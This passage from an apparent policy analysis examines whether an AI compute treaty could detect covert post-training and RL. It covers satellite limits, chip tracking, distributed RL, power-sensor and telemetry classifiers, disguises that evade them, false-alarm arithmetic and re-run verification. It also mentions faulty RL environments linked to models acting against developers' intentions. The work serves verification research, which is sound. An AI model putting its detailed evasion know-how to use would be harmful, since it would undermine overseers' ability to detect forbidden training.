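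| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are larger than this, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power |

They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. Every post-training run in the first table falls below 10 MW, but so do DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and the training of any new model at the draft's limit. Satellites would probably find a site big enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month if its owner had not tried to hide it, but they could not enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves, with or without post-training.

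The evidence for the 10 MW figure is limited. It comes from one open-source program that picks out data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, but the largest of those was only 3.2 MW. The true limit for such a program could therefore be well under 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the figure applies to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

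Chips also become more efficient, doing about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, a 10 MW site filled with new chips five years from now would do ten times as much computation as one filled today. A hidden site benefits from this only if new chips reach it. If chip tracking prevents any new chip from being diverted, inspectors have to find the hidden sites only once, when the agreement starts, and the chips they miss become steadily more outdated.

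### Records of chips and people

Purchase records can reveal chips that satellites can't detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace most of these, leaving around a million untraced.

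For pretraining, that number is useful as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, but it provides almost no reassurance about post-training. One thousand chips, a thousandth of the unexplained million, could do 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning in just over a day, or the same amount of RL in six days to four months.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may have no formal records at all, that a state expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before signing, and that governments may refuse to open military data centers to foreign inspectors.

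Even a well-documented site reveals little about what runs there. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. They overestimated the figure even though Anthropic was one of the most closely watched companies in the industry and was not hiding its data centers. Inspectors under a treaty, however, would have a right to inspect that these outsiders lacked.

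People may be easier to detect than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if a state spread its development over many small clusters. It also suggests using documents from companies that supply other specialised data center components. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Barnett's argument about researchers is perhaps stronger. Relatively few people can advance the state of the art, and a government that recruited them into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence.

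Whether a foreign agency would notice covert post-training depends on what the state wants from it. An expert reduced Kimi K2.5's refusals in about ten hours, and a foreign agency is unlikely to notice so little work by one person. To add a dangerous ability that no published model has, a state would probably need a skilled team and months of experiments, so the programme as a whole would be easier to detect than its final training run.

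### Why RL can use slower links

Pretraining normally uses chips that sit close together. Each group of chips processes its own part of a batch and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before any of them can go on. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), the list of changes for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 128 gigabytes, and four groups would exchange hundreds of gigabytes in every round. Over an ordinary internet connection, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Researchers have found ways to combine results less often, so pretraining over long distances is possible, but developers still usually keep the chips together, which results in large, conspicuous buildings.

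RL involves generating rollouts, which are the model's attempts at problems, and using them to update the weights. Updating the weights requires heavy communication between chips, much as in pretraining. Generating rollouts requires far less, because each copy of the model can work on its own problems independently. Each copy needs only occasional weight updates and sends back text, which is tiny compared with the weights.

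Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) showed in *INTELLECT-2* that this works over the public internet. Their company, Prime Intellect, used RL to further train QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. A central cluster updated the weights, while contributors around the world, some of whom could use consumer graphics cards, generated 4,096 rollouts for each round. Sending out the new 62-gigabyte weights took 14 minutes on average, at a speed that a good home connection can reach. The chips kept working in the meantime, using slightly old weights. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, rollouts from weights up to four steps out of date trained the model as well as fresh ones did. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster.

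Miahi and Belilovsky then found that most of those 62 gigabytes did not need to be sent. RL adjusts weights in very small steps, and chips run models with rounded weights. Most adjustments are too small to change the rounded values, so about 99% of them stay the same from one step to the next. Sending only the weights that changed shrank the update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. They estimate that the chips could then stay busy 90% of the time on a connection of about 0.2 gigabits per second, compared with about 20 for full updates. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold saving, and *NeMo-DCR* (2026) applies compressed updates to RL on models with a trillion parameters. All of this is ordinary commercial engineering that lets developers use whatever chips they can get, wherever the chips are.

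Fast links are therefore an unreliable sign of RL, and a verifier who looked only for tightly connected clusters would miss most of the computation in a run like INTELLECT-2. The experiment is limited evidence about covert training, though, because the part that updated the weights stayed in one place and the model had about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Jaghouar and colleagues also found QwQ-32B less stable to train than a similar model, and suspect its earlier RL was the cause. Many permitted models may be unstable for the same reason, since the best of them have already had a lot of RL.

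Barnett lists several responses to training spread over many sites. A treaty could lower the size at which a cluster must be declared, limit the memory of undeclared clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. The memory limit looks well suited to RL, because every site that generates rollouts must hold a working copy of the model, and the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Monitoring network traffic looks less promising and will get harder as engineers keep shrinking the updates sent between sites. Lowering the declaration size would cover more chips but make the treaty much more intrusive.

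### The same gap in a limit on pretraining loss

A proposal from OpenAI in late 2026 has a similar weakness, although it concerns companies rather than states. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

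Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Because loss misses what RL adds, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it would have stopped the more capable o3. A developer could also raise a model's measured loss without weakening it, and so stay within the limit at almost no cost.

Kaplan's third objection is that developers who can't improve pretraining will put more effort into RL, perhaps on smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this could make AI less safe, because RL carries a greater risk of teaching a model to act against its developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against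 a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the pause to find better training methods.

Before this exchange, Caputo (2025) had pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, although companies were already turning to other methods. Pachocki also named progress outside pretraining as a challenge for his own proposal.

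In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit on pre-training perplexity despite this gap. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems even with the limit in place. They see this as a reason to add other limits, and they think even an incomplete first standard would make later ones easier to agree on. Their argument is persuasive for companies that negotiate in good faith and can amend the standard every few months, but states would find a treaty much harder to amend.

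Kaplan's point about incentives also applies to treaties, but the result depends on the draft. Of the four proposals with a compute cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a separate hard limit on post-training. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, and the other two have no separate rule. If a treaty limited only pretraining, states would do more RL openly, as companies would under a loss limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, RL beyond the cap is a violation, so states would have to do it in secret.

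Loss would also be a worse basis than compute for an agreement between rivals. Measuring it requires running the base model on a test text, which outsiders can't do with a model they don't know exists. Loss is hard to compare even between cooperative companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token without making them better at predicting text. Kaplan would add measures of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These additions would cover RL, but only in models that the developer declares.

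### When nearly all chips are under observation

Supporters of compute treaties can reply that a small run is hard to find only if it uses unmonitored chips. If nearly all AI chips are in monitored facilities, a state has to do its post-training where inspectors can observe it. Barnett observes that relatively few large data centers already hold the great majority of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance. Treaty members could therefore monitor most of the world's capacity without searching for small sites.

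Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis conditionally supports this reply. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards, which some contributors to INTELLECT-2 could use. Older chips that lack built-in security would need external sensors, and it is not yet known whether these can cover every case. Monitoring also gets more expensive when it must detect smaller violations, because more chip owners are able to commit them.

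As Barnett's discussion implies, "nearly all" has to be judged by the number of chips left unmonitored, not by the percentage monitored. If inspectors monitored 99% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, about 200,000 would be left out. Most of those would probably belong to scattered owners with no plans to break a treaty, but a state would need only a few hundred or a few thousand for the runs in the first table. The reply is therefore strong for the case of a company or small country that would have to acquire its chips after the treaty began, but weaker for a large state that kept some back before it signed.

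Monitoring chips catches forbidden training only if inspectors can recognise it. RL makes this harder because most of its computation can go to generating rollouts, which is inference, and the treaty allows inference on existing models.

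## Whether sensors can tell reinforcement learning from inference

Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate rollouts, so sensors have to detect something that happens in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary inference. The best candidate is the step that updates the model's weights.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same cycle, or step, hundreds or thousands of times. The table follows one step through the hardware. The times come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and are for a model with 70 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. (Gradients are the corrections that the training algorithm calculates for each weight.)

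| Stage | Time | What limits its speed | Does permitted inference do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 30–45 seconds | Memory | Yes |
| Scoring them | 5–8 seconds | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Calculating how likely a reference copy of the model was to write them | 4–6 seconds | Arithmetic | Yes, when a model reads a long prompt |
| Computing gradients and updating the weights | 8–12 seconds | Arithmetic | No |
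| Sending the new weights to the generating chips | 0–3 seconds | Network | Only when the owner installs a different model |

Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each one, leaving its arithmetic units idle much of the time. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that ordinary serving has the same limit. Developers use the same software for both jobs, according to *Jet-RL* (2026). Scoring is also inference if a second model does it, or ordinary computing if a program checks the answers.

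The times in the table are for short answers of about 512 tokens. Longer answers make generation a larger part of the step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3-32B in which generation took 49% of the time with normal answers and 58% with long ones. In the main RL stage for the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 81% and 87%. But in a shorter first stage for the larger model, updates took longer than generation, so a high share of inference is common in RL but not universal.

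How much a sensor can detect also depends on how the developer arranges the chips. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes two arrangements. In one, the same GPUs take turns generating rollouts and updating weights, so every chip does some training in every step. In the other, separate groups of GPUs do the two jobs, and the generating group never computes a gradient. Even a perfect classifier would correctly label that group "inference". Inspectors would have to find the updating group, or notice that new weights keep arriving at machines that supposedly serve a fixed model. These deliveries are getting harder to notice, because the compression that Miahi and Belilovsky developed makes each one about a hundred times smaller.

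The updating group isn't always small. In several of the runs that Sharma and colleagues measured, it had four times as many GPUs as the generating group. It can still be harder to spot, because its GPUs may draw less power. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models. During RL on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the generating GPUs drew about 600 watts each. The updating GPUs drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts. A monitor that treated high power as the sign of training would flag the generating GPUs instead of the updating ones.

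### Why the weight update leaves a trace

The weight update includes a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass used in inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them, a physical constraint no operator can avoid.

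That comparison assumes that the chip processes tokens equally efficiently in both cases, but in RL it doesn't. By FLOP count, generating a set of rollouts should take a third as much computation as training on them, yet generation used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Total energy is therefore a poor guide to how much training took place. More generally, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone set only a weak limit on undeclared computation, though re-running the declared work tightens it considerably.

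The way power changes over time is more useful. After computing the gradients, the chip runs the optimizer update, which adjusts the weights. This step moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the current drops briefly and fluctuates differently than in earlier stages. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update makes training stand out most.

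A second pattern appears when many chips train a model together. They stop about once a second to share gradients, and the power draw of the whole data center falls and rises with each pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips answering separate requests do not need these pauses.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's power supply that searches for this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute reading. When runs used the most effective disguise they tried, it detected 87% of them within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small-scale test, that disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model equally well.

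These results are encouraging for detecting large pretraining runs but provide little evidence about covert post-training. The simulation does not include RL, whose long stretches of generation would interrupt the rhythm. It also treats small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background, so it does not test whether the meter could detect a single illegal job of that size. Some permitted work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm and set off the alarm.

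### Readings from the chip itself

Three experiments from 2026 tested real hardware. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. None of these readings gives access to the model or its data, which would make this kind of monitoring easier for companies and governments to accept.

The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-center chip. The runs included training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest to decide whether each 30-second stretch of readings came from training. A random forest is a classifier that takes the majority answer from hundreds of simple decision rules.

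Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. They developed the disguises and the classifier over five rounds, each time designing new disguises to evade the latest classifier and then refitting it. To estimate how well the classifier would work against an unanticipated disguise, they fitted it without one family of disguises at a time and tested it on that family.

| Test | Correct answers |
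|---|---|
| All runs together, disguised and undisguised | 98.2% |
| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 95.2% |
| The same, including disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% |
| The two families designed with that knowledge | 43% and 87% |
| Unfamiliar disguises of training on several GPUs at once | At least 99.6% |
| Disguises already among the classifier's examples | 100% |

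The 98.2% figure is an average over a particular mixture of runs, so it does not predict how often the classifier would catch a determined state. Disguises worked best when their designer could study the classifier and the classifier had no examples of the disguised runs, so inspectors have good reason to keep a detector's details secret and update it often. The result for several GPUs matters more for a treaty than the weak result for single ones, because a single chip can do very little post-training. However, the largest setup tested was one server with eight GPUs.

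All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp object that software under the operator's control reports them, so a state that breaks a treaty could also falsify its readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs hardware that protects the readings and proves where they came from. Until chips have such protection, the experiment is better evidence that a cloud company could monitor its customers than that inspectors could monitor a government.

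### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the cables that supply power to an H200, another Nvidia data-center GPU, and measuring the current 10 million times a second. An inspector could own such a probe and would not have to trust data from the chip itself.

They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. (Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.) A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one measurement in 256.

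Another 680 recordings contained training under four kinds of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp tested each kind on a classifier that had been given examples of only the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three kinds but only 48 to 88% for the fourth. They then added a second test that checks directly for the brief drop in current during an optimizer update. Using both tests raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. They set the second test's threshold to produce no false alarms on the recordings they already had, so it may produce some on new ones.

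The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A state with a modest post-training run and months to spare may accept that delay, though it would matter to a commercial developer in a hurry.

The experiment omits token generation, which is the main activity in most RL runs. Its "inference" consists of passing finished text through the model, which resembles reading a prompt. Generation is limited by memory, as the optimizer update is, so the update may stand out less against generation than it did against the work that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded.

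### Comparing current with declared work

The third experiment, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), partly fills that gap. It also used a probe on an H200. A classifier that looks for training needs examples of it, including disguises that its designers may not have thought of. Kimpson instead recorded the current during the work that an operator had declared, and raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had proposed this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with an external sensor.

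The declared work was generating tokens, reading prompts and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of these activities alone and set it to raise an alarm when at least three of five successive readings did not resemble them. On a separate test day, the chip ran declared inference with 192 episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recordings cut four episodes short. The detector caught the other 188, typically within three seconds, although 47 began while an earlier alarm was still on.

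The detector raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except about half an hour of that time. During that half hour, the chip was generating tokens and the detector raised no alarms, which is statistically compatible with up to six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

The method also depends on good reference recordings. If the reference lacks a kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the chip does that work, and inspectors will soon notice the fault. Other faults can prevent alarms. With one faulty reference, Kimpson's monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the chip is doing what its owner declared. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training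 they run themselves. The test has to resemble the hidden work closely, because a monitor can detect ordinary training and still miss a less obvious kind.

Spreading the recordings over several days matters because the same work can look different from day to day. In a rough check, comparing against a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of token generation from other days. Classifiers also don't transfer reliably to new recordings. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published data and applied both to the new recordings. One caught all three hidden runs in the comparison but also labelled all prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden runs entirely.

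*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes the reverse approach, in which a detector learns only what training looks like. On a single GPU, a detector fitted to the training of Llama models also recognised the training of Qwen models and separated it from inference. This might help inspectors confirm that a declared training run took place. Kimpson's version is more useful for finding hidden work because it reacts to anything undeclared, but that includes harmless work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI.

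### What the experiments leave out

None of the three experiments includes RL. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs range from image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, but all use fixed data. Kimpson used one language model with 168 million parameters. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, covers fine-tuning and inference.

Researchers have measured the power draw of complete RL runs for purposes other than detection. Sharma and colleagues measured runs on up to 80 H100s, both with generation and updates sharing GPUs and with a separate group of GPUs for each. They wanted to save electricity, so they compared clock speeds and did not try to tell RL from customer inference. Morrison and colleagues wanted to calculate the environmental impact of Olmo 3. These measurements show that the experiment needed for a treaty is feasible. Someone would have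 to record the power draw of an RL run split across separate groups of machines and of ordinary serving of the same model, then test whether a detector can tell them apart.

Existing results suggest that a continuously running sensor should detect weight updates if the same chips also generate the rollouts. A typical step for the larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 889 seconds, 770 of them spent on generation, so a five-second recording at a random moment would have about an 87% chance of capturing only generation. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's dataset, by contrast, contains at least one complete optimizer update. A continuous monitor would not miss the update through bad timing. Kimpson's monitor detected episodes as short as five seconds, and the update in the 70-billion-parameter example takes 8 to 12 seconds.

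If separate chips do the updates, a sensor on those chips should also work fairly well, since they do ordinary training in bursts and wait in between. But the generating chips will still look like inference servers. Inspectors who found the updating chips could stop the run, but to learn how much compute it had used, they would have to work out from network records or the operator's documents which other chips had taken part. If nobody monitors the updating chips, sensors on the generating chips will detect only permitted inference.

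Larger scale could make detection easier or harder. Large runs force chips to communicate more, which gives detectors more signal to measure, and Rahman and Tajdari's results for several GPUs support this. But a commercial data center serves many models to many customers at once. Kimpson's method would need reference recordings for every kind of declared work, and Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings grows as more kinds of work are declared.

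### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9% of the training in their data and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. In their experiment, 97% of its alarms were correct, but about 62% of the runs were training. In a monitored facility that is supposed to do only inference, training would make up a far smaller share of the runs, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

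Suppose that inspectors monitor 100,000 chips and check each one once, using 30 seconds of readings. If the error rates stay the same, the result depends on how many chips are really training:

| Chips that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

The first row resembles a large pretraining run, and the last row resembles a small post-training run. With 100 chips in training, inspectors would have to investigate about 32 alarms for each correct one, and a new set of alarms would arrive every 30 seconds.

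Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several chips to raise an alarm together, since the chips in a training run usually work together. If false alarms were independent, all eight chips in a server would almost never raise one at the same time, but the chips in a server often do the same job, so a permitted job that looks like training on one will probably look like training on all eight. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and in the worst case about 380 of these would raise a false alarm at every check. Watching for longer has the same weakness, because it reduces random errors but doesn't help when the classifier consistently mistakes a permitted workload for training.

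At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. For inspectors to receive only one a day, each chip would have to run for about 274 years between false alarms. An experiment that lasts a few hours on one chip can't show that a detector is that reliable, even if the detector raises no false alarms.

A meter for the whole data center has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, because it produces one result where chip sensors produce thousands. At the simulated false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute reading, it would still raise about three false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce that to about one every three years by combining each day's readings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but they would be less able to detect small runs, which are the main concern in covert post-training.

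Even a correct alarm may not indicate a violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone fine-tune an old model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval, and a sensor that detects a weight update does not show which model was changed or how much training it had already received. Owners could declare such jobs in advance, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that the declared job was the one that ran. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which triggers an investigation but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. With thousands of alarms an hour, the first stage of that investigation would have to be automated, for example by re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results.

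## Whether re-running declared work can show that nothing else ran

Sensors show roughly what kind of work a chip is doing. Another way to police a monitored facility is to have its operator declare all the work its chips do, and then test the declaration. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work ran as described and that it took up nearly all of the facility's capacity. If both are true, the facility does not have enough chip-hours left for a violation, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

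### The procedure

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper that invites readers to find its mistakes, follows a single request through the process:

1. Engineers enclose a group of AI servers so that data can enter or leave only through links fitted with network taps, which copy the traffic.
2. The tap converts each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change and does not reveal them. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
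3. The operator lists which hashes belong to which job, such as a customer's request to a particular model.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed computing room inside the data center, along with the details needed to repeat the job.
5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the job and compare the result with the recorded one.
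6. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

An operator who cannot produce data that match the hash fails the check. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. A chip that kept only three digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but their order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are processing together. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and therefore the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different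 outputs, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

Karvonen and colleagues get around this by feeding the finished answer through the model and checking each token in its original context, so one difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator shares the seed, the verifier can recalculate the choice:

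*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the random number for that token, and *T* controls how random the output is. The software picks the token with the highest *z*. The verifier measures how far the operator's token falls below the top one and averages the shortfall over many tokens. With an honest operator, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

Within 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in *T* on one model when honest answers could come from two types of GPU, because the mix of hardware widened the range of honest results. The check also takes less computing time than the original work, since a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

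Even a low rate of honest differences causes problems if the verifier treats each one as suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured these differences on four models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, so 41 to 87% of honest responses contained at least one difference. The paper proposes a running score that tends to rise only if large differences appear more often than they do in honest work. The alarm threshold is set so that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

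If inspectors ran this test separately on the 12,500 servers in the earlier example of 100,000 chips, they could expect at most 125 false alarms in total, compared with thousands an hour from the chip sensors. But the 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to calibrate the test, and commercial data centers often change all three.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to eliminate the differences. Rounding errors are predictable if the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips and how many requests each chip processes together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. With this record, Cankaya's software reproduced outputs exactly without using the same type of Nvidia GPU. The software is a proof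 of concept and has not yet been optimised for speed.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose that a share *p* of a facility's outputs is undeclared and the verifier checks *n* outputs at random. If every check of an undeclared output exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Outputs checked | 1% undeclared | 0.1% undeclared | 0.01% undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
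| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

The verifier needs about 3/*p* checks for a 95% chance of detection, whatever the size of the facility. The verifier must draw the sample from the tap's hashes, because a sample from the operator's own list would miss any output the operator left off.

This method could find even a small RL run in a huge facility, because RL produces many outputs. At INTELLECT-2's 4,096 rollouts per round, 400 rounds would produce about 1.6 million. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, the verifier would have to randomly check about one in every 550,000 of the facility's outputs. Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day, so the verifier would need about 31,000 checks a day. These would take a negligible share of the fleet's computing power.

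The calculation assumes that a check will detect any rollout it covers. If checks detected only half of them, the verifier would need twice as many checks. If 0.1% of checks failed without any cheating, 31,000 checks a day would produce 31 false accusations. Cankaya warns that a state could pass off real violations as malfunctions if faults were common, and that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed check.

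### Whether the declared work fills the facility

Sampling outputs does not reveal work whose results never leave the facility, so the verifier also has to account for the chips' time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to calculate a customer's compute:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

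Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The verifier can rearrange the formula to find how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

Suppose that 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for six days, or 144,000 chip-hours. The operator declares 10²³ FLOP of inference, which would take 96% of that time at 20% utilisation but only 48% at 40%. If the verifier assumes 40% and an honest operator achieved only 20%, about half the facility's time will look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 20% and the operator achieved 40%, the chips could have spent about half their time on something else.

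*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. It suggests narrowing the uncertainty by comparing the declared work with known examples or power-sensor readings. The verifier could also help honest operators run their chips more efficiently.

The next table shows how small the remaining error would have to be. It uses the earlier chip estimates to compare several runs with the monthly capacity of a facility with 10,000 H100s.

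| Run | Share of the month's chip-hours |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 13% |
| The largest new model the draft treaty allows | 4% |
| 10²³ FLOP of fine-tuning | 0.4% |
| 10²³ FLOP of RL | 2 to 39% |

With an error of 5%, the verifier would notice DeepSeek-V3's pretraining but not its fine-tuning. RL would be easier to notice than fine-tuning, unless the operator could pass off the rollouts as ordinary inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for months and accepts that smaller violations may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

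### What the verifier would need for RL

For RL, the verifier has to establish which model wrote the outputs and whether anyone used them to update a model's weights.

If a state trains a permitted model, the first round of rollouts comes from that model and will pass a re-run. Later rounds come from changed weights, but each training step leaves nearly all the rounded weights unchanged, so a few steps may alter the outputs less than rounding does in an honest run. After hundreds of steps, the difference should be easier to detect. Karvonen and colleagues mainly studied compressed models, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so their results don't show how soon a verifier would notice the training.

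Exact re-runs would help because they leave no rounding noise that could hide a small change. The operator could also record fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which Karvonen and colleagues used to detect a compressed model from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it, so for RL the verifier would also need the seed-based check.

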